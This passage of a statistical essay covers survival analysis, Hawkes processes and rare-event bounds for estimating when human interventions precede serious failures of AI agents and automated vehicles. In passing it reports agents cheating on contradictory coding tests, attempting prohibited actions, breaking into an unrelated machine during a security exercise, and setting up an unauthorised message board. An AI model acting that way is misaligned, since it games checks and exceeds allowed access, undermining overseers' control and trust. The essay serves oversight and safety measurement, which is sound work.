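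Predicting what happens within a limited number of attempts requires knowing the size of the hazards as well as their ratio. In Bouke's example, an agent has equal hazards of completing its task and of acting out of scope. With both at 0.01, it acts out of scope within ten attempts about 9% of the time, but with both at 0.1 it does so about 45% of the time.

The formula also gives the largest step limit that keeps failures below a chosen level. With the hazards above, a company that would accept failure coming first in 0.2% of runs could allow 26 steps. If it would accept 0.5%, it would need no limit, because the probability never rises above 0.41%. Both results depend on the hazards staying constant, and Bouke warns that the hazards may change if the agent behaves differently under a different limit.

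The cumulative incidence of failure depends on all three hazards, so it can fall without the agent becoming any safer per step. If the completion hazard doubled to 0.04, a failure would come first in 0.20% of runs instead of 0.29%, because runs would be shorter. A company should want that improvement, but it shouldn't take it as evidence of better judgment by the agent. Stopping can have the same effect. Bouke cites a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When the researchers allowed GPT-5 to flag a task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The model may have stopped before it would have cheated, or the new option may also have made it less inclined to cheat at any given step. The two overall rates are consistent with either explanation.

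Bouke splits the hazard of an out-of-scope effect into the probability that the agent attempts one and the probability that the attempt succeeds. A failure hazard of 0.0001 per step could mean one dangerous attempt every 500 steps, with 5% of attempts succeeding, or one every 10,000 steps, with all of them succeeding. Better training might help more in one case and stricter permissions in the other. In one study in the audit, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but carried one out in only three. An agent that meets a block may choose its next attempt differently, so the split doesn't completely separate the agent's contribution from the environment's.

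### What treating other endings as censoring measures

With the same hazards, treating completions and interventions as censoring gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9999^50, or 0.50%. This estimates how often a run would fail within 50 steps if nothing else could end it. It assumes that the runs that completed or had an intervention would otherwise have faced the same failure hazard as the runs that continued.

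That assumption is doubtful for interventions. People tend to stop agents that seem about to do damage, so the runs they stop are probably riskier than the rest, and 0.50% would then be too low. The assumption hardly makes sense for completions, because an agent that has finished its task has no further steps in which to fail. Even if it held, the figure without interventions would be 0.32% rather than 0.50%, because most runs would still complete.

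### When censoring is harmless

The Aalen–Johansen estimator uses the runs still under observation to estimate what would have happened in the rest of a censored run. This works if the reason observation stopped is unrelated to what the agent would have done next. A step limit set in advance meets that condition, as does copying every log at midnight.

It fails if a user closes a laptop because the agent seems stuck, or if software ends runs that keep repeating themselves. Bouke therefore requires the design to fix the limit, and assigns a separate hazard to a monitor that stops runs, as it does to completion and the other endings. The analyst can do the same for any stop that depends on the agent's behaviour, if the log records why the run stopped.

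When the reason a log ended is unknown, it helps to calculate the highest and lowest possible incidence of failure. In the ten runs above, suppose the logs of runs 3 and 7 ended because the agents were damaging the machines that stored them. The incidence of serious failure by step 50 would be 30% if both runs would have gone on to fail, and 10% if neither would have. The estimate of 15.2% comes from assuming that these two runs were like the ones that continued.

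An agent that knows its limit may hurry or take risks as the limit approaches. The estimate is still valid for that limit, but an analyst can't extend it to a longer one. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, 90 did not state whether the agent knew its limit.

### After the first event

An analysis of first events leaves out anything that happens later. In the log of 100,000 runs, 28 of the 40 serious failures were first events and 12 followed an intervention, so the cumulative incidence of failure would exclude those 12. Bouke describes a similar case, in which an Anthropic research model broke into a machine during a security exercise, then stopped its attack when it realised that the machine had nothing to do with its task. A first-event analysis would record the break-in but not the stop.

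A multi-state model keeps following the run. It has a state for each situation the run can be in, such as "agent working" or "person in control", and a hazard for each possible move between states. Suppose the hazards before the first intervention are those above and every intervention is a takeover.

| State | Possible move | Hazard per step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working, no takeover yet | Completion | 0.02 |
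| | Takeover | 0.004 |
| | Serious failure | 0.0001 |
| Person in control | Control returns to the agent | 0.10 |
| | Person completes the task | 0.05 |
| Agent working after a takeover | Completion | 0.02 |
| | Another takeover | 0.004 |
| | Serious failure | 0.0005 |

The failure hazard is higher after a takeover because takeovers are more likely on difficult tasks. For simplicity, we assume that nothing fails while the person is in control and that there is no step limit.

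Let x be the probability that a run eventually fails once the agent has control back. Two thirds of takeovers end with control returning to the agent, since 0.10 is two thirds of 0.15, so a run in the middle of a takeover eventually fails with probability 2x/3. From the last three rows of the table:

x = (0.0005 + 0.004 × 2x/3) / 0.0245

This gives 2.3% for x, so 1.5% of first takeovers eventually lead to a serious failure. A takeover comes first in 16.6% of runs, so 0.25% of all runs fail after one. Adding the 0.41% that fail before any takeover gives 0.67%. The prior-intervention share is therefore 38%, and the post-intervention failure rate, counted by runs, is 1.5%. The same model gives the intervention-first probability and both measures that depend on later events.

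In real logs the hazards vary by step, so the full Aalen–Johansen estimator puts the estimated transition probabilities for each step into a matrix and multiplies the matrices in order. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) estimated such probabilities by tracking how users moved between normal driving, alert and takeover over three scenes of a highway scenario. Of the 57 users in alert in the first scene, 25 were in takeover in the second, so the estimated probability of that transition is 25/57, or 43.9%. Of the users in takeover in the first scene, 83.3% stayed there in the second, and 76.3% of those in takeover in the second stayed there in the third. Multiplying these two percentages gives a 64% chance of remaining in takeover throughout.

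That multiplication assumes that users who had been in takeover since the first scene were no more likely to stay in it than users who had just arrived. This is the Markov assumption, that a run's next move depends only on its present state and step. Semi-Markov models relax it by letting the hazards also depend on how long the run has been in that state. In *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025), control passes to the driver at once in an emergency, but a driver who chooses to take over has to wait through a lockout period while the vehicle checks that the driver is ready. The chance that a chosen takeover is completed therefore depends on how long ago the driver asked. If the hazards depend on a run's full history, estimating them requires a model of the whole event sequence.

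Estimating the return of control requires records of it, which datasets built around takeovers often lack. *BATON* (2026), however, records switches both into and out of automated driving, over a total of 204.9 hours on real roads with 173 drivers.

### Survival analysis of language-model agents

Bouke found that researchers had applied these methods to agents' runs only with a single kind of event. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), the event is eating a marshmallow. The researchers adapted a psychological test in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent stated whether it would wait or eat, and eating ended the run. They collected 84,540 runs with eight models and varied the instructions, for example by telling an agent that it was a child or that it craved marshmallows.

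The data have one row per step of each run, recording whether the agent ate at that step. A logistic regression on these rows estimates the hazard, with a separate baseline for each step and an effect for each condition. The odds of eating at a given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent in the role of a child as for one in the role of an adult. Being able to see what other agents did made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.99).

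Agents ate in 14,025 runs, or 16.6% (the paper gives 17.6%, possibly an average over the experimental conditions). In 6.2% of runs they ate at the first step, and the hazard was low after that. This early peak came mainly from some of the models, so a single hazard curve would not describe any of the eight well. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both an early and a late peak.

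Every run ended when the agent ate or reached step 20. The Kaplan–Meier estimator was the right choice because there were no competing events and the step limit was fixed in advance. It would be wrong for a coding agent that users can interrupt, but the same table would still work if each row recorded one of four outcomes (completion, intervention, serious failure or none). The models are old and the failure was harmless, so we can learn little from the hazards about deployed agents. The study does show that step-by-step hazards can be estimated when the logs are complete.

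### Driver takeovers

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from systems that steer and control speed. For their hazard model, they selected 1,887 episodes in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. They followed each episode for up to three seconds in quarter-second steps, and the system disengaged within that time in 308 of them.

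The model relates the hazard to looming, which is the speed at which the gap is closing divided by the length of the gap. The researchers also simulated how a typical driver would have braked over the previous second, and measured how far actual looming exceeded simulated looming. An excess of 0.01 per second raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%. This suggests that drivers take over when the system brakes less than they would. But adding the simulated driver improved prediction only a little. Given one interval that ended in a disengagement and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% without the simulated driver.

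These data can't be used to estimate how often drivers take over in such episodes, because the researchers chose 619 of the 1,887 episodes for having a takeover, sometimes after the three seconds were up, and then added 1,268 without one for comparison. Dividing 308 by 1,887 gives 16%, but with ten times as many comparison episodes, the result would have been 2.3%. The odds ratio is much less sensitive to the number of comparison episodes. Wang and Zhou say that absolute probabilities would require continuous records of driving. Likewise, a company that saves only the agent logs around interventions can learn what makes interventions more likely, but not how often they come first.

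Taking over did not make the cars safe immediately. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the time left until impact at current speeds fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. A multi-state model of driving would therefore need a separate hazard for the first seconds after a takeover.

The researchers also estimated that 75.5% of these conflicts were over within five seconds, but this figure depends heavily on censoring. They saw 1,021 of the 2,031 conflicts end. In 772 others the system lost track of the vehicle ahead, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that these would have ended as quickly as the conflicts still under observation. But a conflict was already over if the vehicle ahead had turned off the road, and may have been getting worse if the sensor had failed. The figure would be 88% if all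 772 were counted as resolved and 50% if none were. When Wang and Zhou kept only the 994 cases with the same vehicle in view throughout, they got 78.0%, which is reassuring, though they acknowledge that those cases may differ from the ones in which tracking failed.

### Hazards that only seem to fall

The failure hazard in a pooled log can fall as runs go on even though no individual run gets any safer. This matters because a company might respond to a falling hazard by supervising the early steps closely and relaxing later. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure (which can mean any unsuccessful ending) at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the first step, the average hazard is 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the easy runs are still going but only 12% of the hard ones, so the average hazard has fallen to 2.2%.

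In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this for data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR plots an agent's success rate against the time each task takes a human. Several analysts had fitted survival curves to such plots and concluded that an agent's hazard declines during a task. Zhao shows that curves of this kind are equally compatible with a constant or even rising hazard on every task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Measuring the same curve more precisely therefore wouldn't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

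Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard really falls during a run or only appears to because some tasks are easier than others. In the example, 47% of runs get through 20 steps. If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard really fell, two runs of the same task would both get through 22% of the time (47% squared). With easy and hard tasks mixed, both get through 34% of the time, because two runs of an easy task usually both succeed. This is also the share of single runs that get through 40 steps, because when each task has a constant hazard, two runs of 20 steps carry the same risk as one run of 40, however much the tasks differ.

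Zhao turns this into a test. The analyst finds the task length at which single runs succeed as often as both runs in a pair succeed at, say, 30 minutes. If that length is 60 minutes, the hazard is constant. A shorter length indicates a rising hazard, and a longer one indicates a falling hazard. The test showed no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's two public data releases. In the older release, it indicated a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, it did so for three of the five such models with enough data when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, and for none of ten when the analysis kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

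The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore weaker than the evidence against inferring a falling hazard from METR's curve. The test also assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent, but runs that share a faulty server tend to fail together, which can make a constant hazard look like a rising one. It also treats a one-hour task as a longer version of a half-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this because they don't include any task at two lengths.

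Differences between tasks can be very large. In a 2026 security evaluation at OpenAI, agents set up an unauthorised message board to discuss their tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed. Bouke calculates from these figures that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

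Such differences also undermine the assumption behind the 0.50% above. If hard tasks produce more interventions and more failures, users will tend to stop the harder runs early, leaving easier ones. An analyst who treats the interventions as censoring will then underestimate the risk, even if users choose at random when to step in on any given task. Estimating the hazards separately for each type of task reduces the problem. Repeating tasks in a test environment can show how much difficulty varies, but the evidence will come mainly from completions and interventions, because few tasks would produce two serious failures.

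## Models of whole event sequences

The multi-state model above gives an agent the same failure hazard after every takeover, whatever happened earlier in the run. That is unlikely to be true of real agents and users. If two tool calls fail and a warning appears in quick succession, the user is probably more likely to step in during the next minute, and the agent may be closer to doing damage. The same three events spread over hours may be only weak evidence of either.

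The latest event alone can greatly change the chance of an intervention. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, calls to ExitPlanMode, which an agent uses to finalise its plan, made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last tool calls before a user interrupted. Interruptions were therefore roughly a hundred times as common after this call as after an average one. The agent hadn't changed any code at that point, so the call made an intervention much more likely without obviously making a failure more likely. A model needs to allow an event to affect the chances of intervention and failure differently.

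One simple approach is to take the regression that Bogdanov and colleagues used for their marshmallow test and add a column for the number of failed tool calls in the previous five steps. This would be enough to predict the next step. Predicting an hour ahead is harder because the model must also predict the failed calls that will happen in the meantime.

### Intensity

A marked temporal point process is a probability model for a sequence of events, each with a time and a type, called a mark. For an agent, the types might be failed tool call, warning, intervention and serious failure. The intensity of a type is its expected rate at a particular moment, given everything that has happened up to then. If the intensity of interventions is 0.01 per minute, the chance of one in the next second is about 1 in 6,000. Intensity is the continuous-time counterpart of the hazard, except that the event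 can recur and need not end the run.

The simplest case has constant rates. If A happens at rate a and B at rate b, independently of each other and of the past, then

P(A before B) = a / (a + b)

If interventions occur at a rate of a = 0.01 per minute and serious failures at b = 0.0001 per minute, an intervention comes first 99.0% of the time. Multiplying that probability by 1 − e^(−(a + b)T) gives the probability that an intervention comes first within T minutes, which is 45.0% for one hour. The probability that a serious failure comes first within the hour is 0.45%. These calculations use the continuous-time versions of the constant-hazard formulas in the previous section.

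Counts of independent events have a variance about equal to their mean, so analysts can test for independence by comparing the two. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, did this for 479 disengagements in California between December 2017 and November 2019, using a model that gave each manufacturer its own rate per mile, which could rise or fall steadily over time. The monthly counts for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as independent events would, but the variance was about twice the expected level for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. The extra variance weakens the evidence that Waymo's rate, which seemed to fall by 2% a month, was really declining. The estimate was 1.9 standard errors from zero if the events were independent, but only 1.3 after allowing for the extra variance.

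The extra variance may arise because one disengagement makes another more likely soon afterwards. Pan and colleagues point out that changes in the routes or the fleet could also cause it. The state's reports can't be used to distinguish these explanations at short time scales, because they give only the date of each disengagement and the monthly mileage, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

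### Events that make other events more likely

In a Hawkes process, each event raises the intensity of later events, and the effect then fades. Some statisticians call such a process self-exciting. In the most common version, the effect fades exponentially:

λₖ(t) = μₖ + the sum, over all earlier events, of αₖⱼ × e^(−β(t − τ))

Here λₖ(t) is the intensity of type k at time t, and μₖ is its background rate. An earlier event of type j at time τ adds αₖⱼ to the intensity when it happens, and β controls how quickly that addition fades.

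Suppose the background rates are 0.01 interventions and 0.0001 serious failures per minute, as above. A failed tool call adds 0.03 to the intensity of interventions and 0.0005 to that of serious failures. A warning adds 0.10 and 0.001, respectively. With β at 0.5 per minute, each effect halves about every 1.4 minutes. The run below has two failed tool calls and a warning.

| Minute | Event | Interventions per minute | Serious failures per minute |
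|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run starts | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| 2 | Failed tool call | 0.040 | 0.00060 |
| 4 | Failed tool call | 0.051 | 0.00078 |
| 5 | Warning | 0.135 | 0.00151 |
| 10 | None | 0.020 | 0.00022 |

The intensities are those just after each event. At minute 5, for example, the intervention intensity is the background rate of 0.010, plus 0.007 remaining from the first failed call, 0.018 from the second and 0.100 from the warning. If the warning had come at minute 2 and the failed calls at minutes 4 and 5, the total would have been only 0.081, so the intensity depends on the order of events.

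Just after the warning, the intensities of interventions and failures are both about 14 or 15 times their background levels. Interventions are still about 90 times as frequent as failures, so an intervention is very likely to come first. But a failure in the next minute is much more likely than it was at the start of the run, and a company that looked only at which event tends to come first would miss that increase.

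Failed tool calls can also trigger more failed tool calls. If each one raises their intensity by 0.2 per minute, it directly triggers 0.4 more on average (0.2 divided by 0.5). Those trigger others in turn, for a total of about 0.67. If each failed call directly triggered one or more others on average, the process would be unstable, and the model would predict cascades that can go on forever.

Pan and colleagues summarise a simulation study of automated vehicles in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the vehicle. A model in which an error in one module raises the error rate in the others fitted the data better than separate models for each module. The researchers knew where each problem started because they had injected the errors themselves.

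Ordinary logs don't have that advantage, and differences between tasks can look like excitation. Suppose half of an agent's tasks produce 0.5 failed tool calls an hour and the other half produce 4, and that no failed call ever causes another. After an hour without a failed call, the expected rate is 0.6 an hour, because the task is probably an easy one. After an hour with three, it is 3.8. A Hawkes model fitted to the pooled log would probably show failed calls triggering more failed calls. Zhao identified the same problem with hazards that seem to fall during a task, and repeated runs of the same task can help here too. The model could still be useful for deciding when to alert a user, but a company that spent money on preventing the early failed calls in this example would not reduce the later ones.

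### The "A before B" query

If interventions and serious failures occur at constant rates, the probability that an intervention comes first is the intervention rate divided by the sum of the two rates. The probability is much harder to calculate when the rates depend on history, because a failed tool call or a warning can change them at any time before the first intervention or failure. The calculation has to average over every possible sequence and timing of these events.

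The usual method, naive simulation, is to generate many complete runs from the fitted model and count how often A comes before B. This works well for common events but is inefficient for rare ones. If a serious failure comes first in 1 run in 10,000, simulating 100,000 runs would give about 10 hits, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the relative error would be about 32%. Reducing it to 10% would take a million runs, of which only about 100 would be hits.

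Boyd, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Querying of Continuous-Time Event Sequences*, developed a more efficient method. It uses importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a different, more convenient process and weighting them to correct for the difference. It has four steps:

1. Start from the history so far, such as the first five minutes of a run.
2. Simulate the future with the intensities of A and B set to zero. Failed tool calls and warnings still happen at their usual intensities, but no intervention or serious failure can occur.
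3. At each time t in the simulated future, use the original model to calculate the probability that neither A nor B would have happened yet, given the other events. This is the weight.
4. Multiply the weight by the intensity of A at that time, add up the results over all times, and average over the simulated futures.

As a formula, with λ_A and λ_B for the intensities of A and B:

P(A before B) = average of ∫₀^∞ λ_A(t) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ_A(s) + λ_B(s)] ds) dt

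The weight is the exponential, which comes from the likelihood of a sequence. That likelihood is the product of the intensities at the times of the events, multiplied by the exponential of minus the total intensity added up over the whole period. This exponential factor accounts for the times when nothing happened. Events other than A and B have the same intensity in both processes, so their part of the likelihood cancels, leaving only the exponential for A and B.

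Boyd and colleagues forbid A and B because it is easy to forbid an event in such a model, but there is no obvious way to force one to happen at a particular time. The method also gets more information from each simulation, because a weighted future includes the chance of A and B at every moment, while a naive run shows only whether A came first.

### Two futures worked by hand

In this simplified example, the rates of intervention and serious failure change only when a warning appears. When one does, the intervention rate rises from 0.01 to 0.10 per minute, and the serious failure rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 per minute. We simulate two futures with interventions and failures forbidden, one in which no warning appears for an hour and one in which a warning appears after 10 minutes.

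| Within one hour | No warning | Warning at 10 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention first | 45.0% | 97.6% | 71.3% |
| Serious failure first | 0.45% | 1.86% | 1.15% |
| Neither | 54.6% | 0.6% | 27.6% |

In the second future, for example, neither event happens in the first 10 minutes with a probability of 90.4%, and a failure comes first in about 1.95% of those cases. Multiplying these gives 1.76%, and the first 10 minutes add another 0.10%.

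If half of all futures looked like the first and half like the second, averaging 100 of them would estimate the probability that failure comes first with a typical error of 6%. With 100 naive runs, the typical error would be 93%. Naive simulation would need about 230 times as many samples to match the weighted estimate.

The integral in the formula runs to infinity, but a simulation has to stop at some time T. Boyd and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds on the probability that A comes first, and take the midpoint. The lower bound assumes that B would have come first in every case still undecided at T, and the upper bound assumes that A would have. In the example, stopping after an hour gives bounds of 71.3% and 98.8% on the probability that an intervention eventually comes first, with a midpoint of 85%. Interventions are 50 to 100 times as frequent as failures in both states, so the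 true figure is between 98% and 99%, and an hour is too short to estimate it well. In their main experiments, Boyd and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing each simulation until the bounds were within one percentage point of each other.

Even a gap of one percentage point between the bounds can be too wide for serious failures. If failure comes first with probability 0.01%, the midpoint could be about 0.5%, fifty times too high. The intervention-first probability has a stated span, so analysts who want it can set T to that span and use the integral for A directly, without a midpoint.

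For agents, the set B has to include completion as well as serious failure, because completion also ends a run. The result is then the cumulative incidence of intervention from the previous section, but with hazards that depend on the run's history. The method stops at the first A or B, so it can't by itself give the prior-intervention share or the post-intervention failure rate. Estimating those requires simulating what happens after the intervention.

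Some log lines record several things at once, such as a tool call that both failed and broke a permission rule. *Probabilistic Modeling for Sequences of Sets in Continuous-Time* (2023) extends the same queries to such events.

### How much the method gains

Boyd and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets of user behaviour.

| Dataset | Sequences | Event types | What an event is |
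|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 34,935 | 182 | Reviewing a film, with two genres as its type |
| MOOC | 6,863 | 97 | An action by a student on an online course |
| Taobao | 17,777 | 1,000 | Viewing a product page, with the product's category as its type |

A neural Hawkes process, in which a neural network learns how past events change the intensities, was trained on each dataset. For 1,000 test sequences from each dataset, the model was given the first five events and used to answer queries about the rest. In "A before B" queries, A and B were each a random third of the event types.

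The researchers report that their method is 1,000 times more efficient on average for hitting-time queries, which concern whether an event of a certain type will happen before a given time. Naive simulation would need about 1,000 times as many samples for the same variance. They describe the reduction in variance for "A before B" queries as similar, but each sample also takes much longer to compute. For predicting the type of an event several places ahead, the median efficiency gain was only a factor of 1.9 to 2.7.

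The average may also overstate the typical gain, because a minority of queries with very large gains may be raising it. For the same number of samples, the error was about ten times smaller, which would correspond to a hundredfold gain in efficiency. In preliminary tests with simpler models, the largest gains came on queries with low probabilities, which is encouraging for rare failures. But the "A before B" tests used a random third of all event types, which isn't rare, so they don't show how well the method works when B is a serious failure.

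The tests measure only how accurately the method computes what the model implies. Boyd and colleagues compared their estimates with estimates from 5,000 samples of the same model, not with how often A came before B in the data. If a model had learned a failure rate ten times too low, the method would reproduce that error.

That limits how much better simulation can help a company with few failures. Suppose its log contains ten serious failures. Even with constant rates and perfect computation, the estimated failure rate would have a relative error of about 32%, the same as with ten hits in a naive simulation. More computing can increase the number of simulated hits but not the number of failures in the log. A Hawkes model makes the problem worse because it also requires estimating how much each type of event raises the failure rate. With 20 event types, that means estimating 21 numbers from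 ten failures. This kind of problem didn't arise with the Taobao data because the researchers kept only the 1,000 most common categories, but an analyst of agents can't discard serious failures just because they are rare.

### CowCorpus

Interventions are common enough to learn from. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* introduced CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 runs in which a person and an agent worked together on web tasks. Twenty participants each did ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice. The agent ran on GPT-4o in a browser extension. It showed each action before taking it, and the user could pause it or take control at any time. The log records each action, when it happened, who took it and what the page looked like.

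The researchers grouped the participants by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, when they stepped in and whether they gave control back.

| Pattern | Interventions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rare and usually late | User tends to keep control |
| Hands-on | Frequent and fairly late | User and agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Very rare | Agent does nearly everything |
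| Collaborative | Selective and earlier | User consistently gives control back |

The same failed click could therefore lead one user to intervene and another to do nothing. A model that doesn't account for the user would average over these differences, which could then look like effects of earlier events, as with easy and hard tasks. But the four patterns are less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers chose to look for four groups among only 20 people.

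They then trained language models to predict, at each agent step, whether the user would intervene. The best was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google. It was right on 85.3% of the 251 test steps, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention. Judging from the reported percentages, Gemma correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. Claude 4 Sonnet, without fine-tuning, predicted 12 but raised 55 false alarms. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is the number of percentage points by which fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy. Before fine-tuning, Gemma was right on only 24% of steps because it predicted an intervention at nearly all of them.

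The paper's Perfect Timing Score is a more useful measure of timing. It rewards a prediction at exactly the right step and penalises earlier false alarms by the square of their distance from that step. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.303, Claude 0.293 and a rule that always predicted an intervention 0.151. Fine-tuning may have made Gemma much more selective but not much better than Claude at timing.

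The researchers also tested Claude with the history of the user's own actions included, which raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 81.4%. Those percentages would fit 45 and 48 correct predictions out of 59, which would be a difference of only three steps. The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence that the history helps.

CowCorpus lacks several things needed to estimate how often an intervention precedes a serious failure. Most importantly, the paper describes no labels for harmful outcomes. The tasks were also mostly low-stakes. At the failure rate in the invented log of 100,000 runs, 400 runs would contain 0.16 serious failures on average. A model trained on these data could estimate the intensity of interventions but not of failures.

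Participants also had up to three attempts at each task and chose which one to submit, so the worst attempts may be missing. The researchers found that some users stopped the agent preemptively on tasks they had already had to repeat. The error that prompted such an intervention may be in an unsubmitted attempt, and therefore missing from the recorded history.

The number of interventions is uncertain. The paper reports a total of 1,476 human steps, but its averages of 1.6 per standard task and 0.9 per task of the participant's choice imply only about 500. Splitting the data by user group reduces the numbers further. The Takeover group had just 11 intervention steps, and a model trained on the Hands-on group predicted them better than the model trained on the Takeover group did.

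### Point processes and agents so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a point process to interventions and serious failures in the logs of deployed agents. The closest work models when agents become active, using ideas from Hawkes processes, in which recent activity prompts more activity. *HawkesLLM* (2026) uses a Hawkes process in a text simulation to estimate how much activity at one node of a network raises activity at others. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) uses one to decide when simulated people send emails, because language models were bad at reproducing daily rhythms. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) applies the same idea to replies on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but doesn't claim that a Hawkes process generated the data.

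The main obstacle is probably a lack of data, since the mathematics has existed for decades. Pan and colleagues say that researchers still have no long-running field log of agents that records exposure alongside details such as handoffs, checks and repairs. A company that stores the time of every tool call and permission decision could fit a point process to its interventions now. To model serious failures as well, it would have to link each failure to the run that caused it, and it might have only a handful of failures.

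## Estimates from very few serious failures

The invented log of 100,000 runs has 40 serious failures, more than many companies will ever record for one agent, but its estimates are still imprecise. An intervention preceded 12 of the 40 failures, so the prior-intervention share is 30%. If the same agent had another 40 failures on similar tasks, the company could easily find 8 or 16 with a prior intervention.

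### Exact intervals

If 12 of 40 failures had a prior intervention, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share is 17% to 47%. This interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If the true share were 17%, 12 or more of 40 failures would have a prior intervention only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 47%, 12 or fewer would have one only 2.5% of the time.

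| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention-first probability | 4,997 of 100,000 | 5.0% | 4.9% to 5.1% |
| Serious failures per run | 40 of 100,000 | 0.040% | 0.029% to 0.054% |
| Prior-intervention share | 12 of 40 | 30% | 17% to 47% |
| Post-intervention failure rate | 12 of 5,000 | 0.24% | 0.12% to 0.42% |

The company that was considering a review after every intervention expected 417 reviews per failure caught, but given the last interval, the true figure could be anywhere from about 240 to 810, or 40 to 134 hours of work. A serious failure was about nine times as likely after an intervention as in a run without one, but the interval for that ratio runs from about 4 to 19. The company can be fairly sure that serious failures are more likely after an intervention, but not how much more likely.

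Many analysts approximate the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 12 of 40, this gives 16% to 44%, which is close enough to the exact interval. For 1 of 40, it gives −2% to 7%, while the exact interval is 0.06% to 13%.

Adding runs without failures would not make the estimate of the prior-intervention share more precise, because only failures enter the calculation. With ten times as many failures, and interventions before 120 of the 400, the interval would be 26% to 35%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many failures.

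### When there are no failures

A log with no serious failures can't give a prior-intervention share at all, since there is nothing to divide by. It can still give an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

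n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p = 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333. The rule puts the whole 5% on one side because a rate can't be lower than zero.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,500, the company would need 7,500 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.74, and the company would need 11,850 runs. An agent that fails once in 2,500 runs on average has a 67% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so a pilot of that size with no failures is weak evidence of safety.

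Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. In 2,000 attempts, neither the original model nor the trained one typically fails, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15% for both, and nobody can tell whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had helped. The researchers also cite a 2,800-run evaluation of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading. By the rule of three, a million similar runs could still contain about a thousand cases of misgrading.

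### How much exposure a low rate requires

People die on US roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate a rate that low. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate it with 95% confidence, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the rule of three again, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

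Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. An estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet.

A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025), a researcher on software reliability, defended Kalra and Paddock's argument as straightforward classical inference. He pointed out that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes. That assumption seems the harder problem for a large fleet, because a manufacturer would replace the software many times in 14 years.

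Software agents can accumulate exposure much faster than cars, but their developers replace the models more often. A company that pools runs from three successive models gets a narrower interval around an average that may not describe the model it uses now.

### Using what the company knew beforehand

Bayesian estimation combines the log with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the failure rate before seeing the data. For a probability, the convenient choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After x failures in n runs, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters a + x and b + n − x, and the estimated failure rate is

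(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like a + b extra runs, of which a failed. The table shows four priors combined with the same 10,000 failure-free runs.

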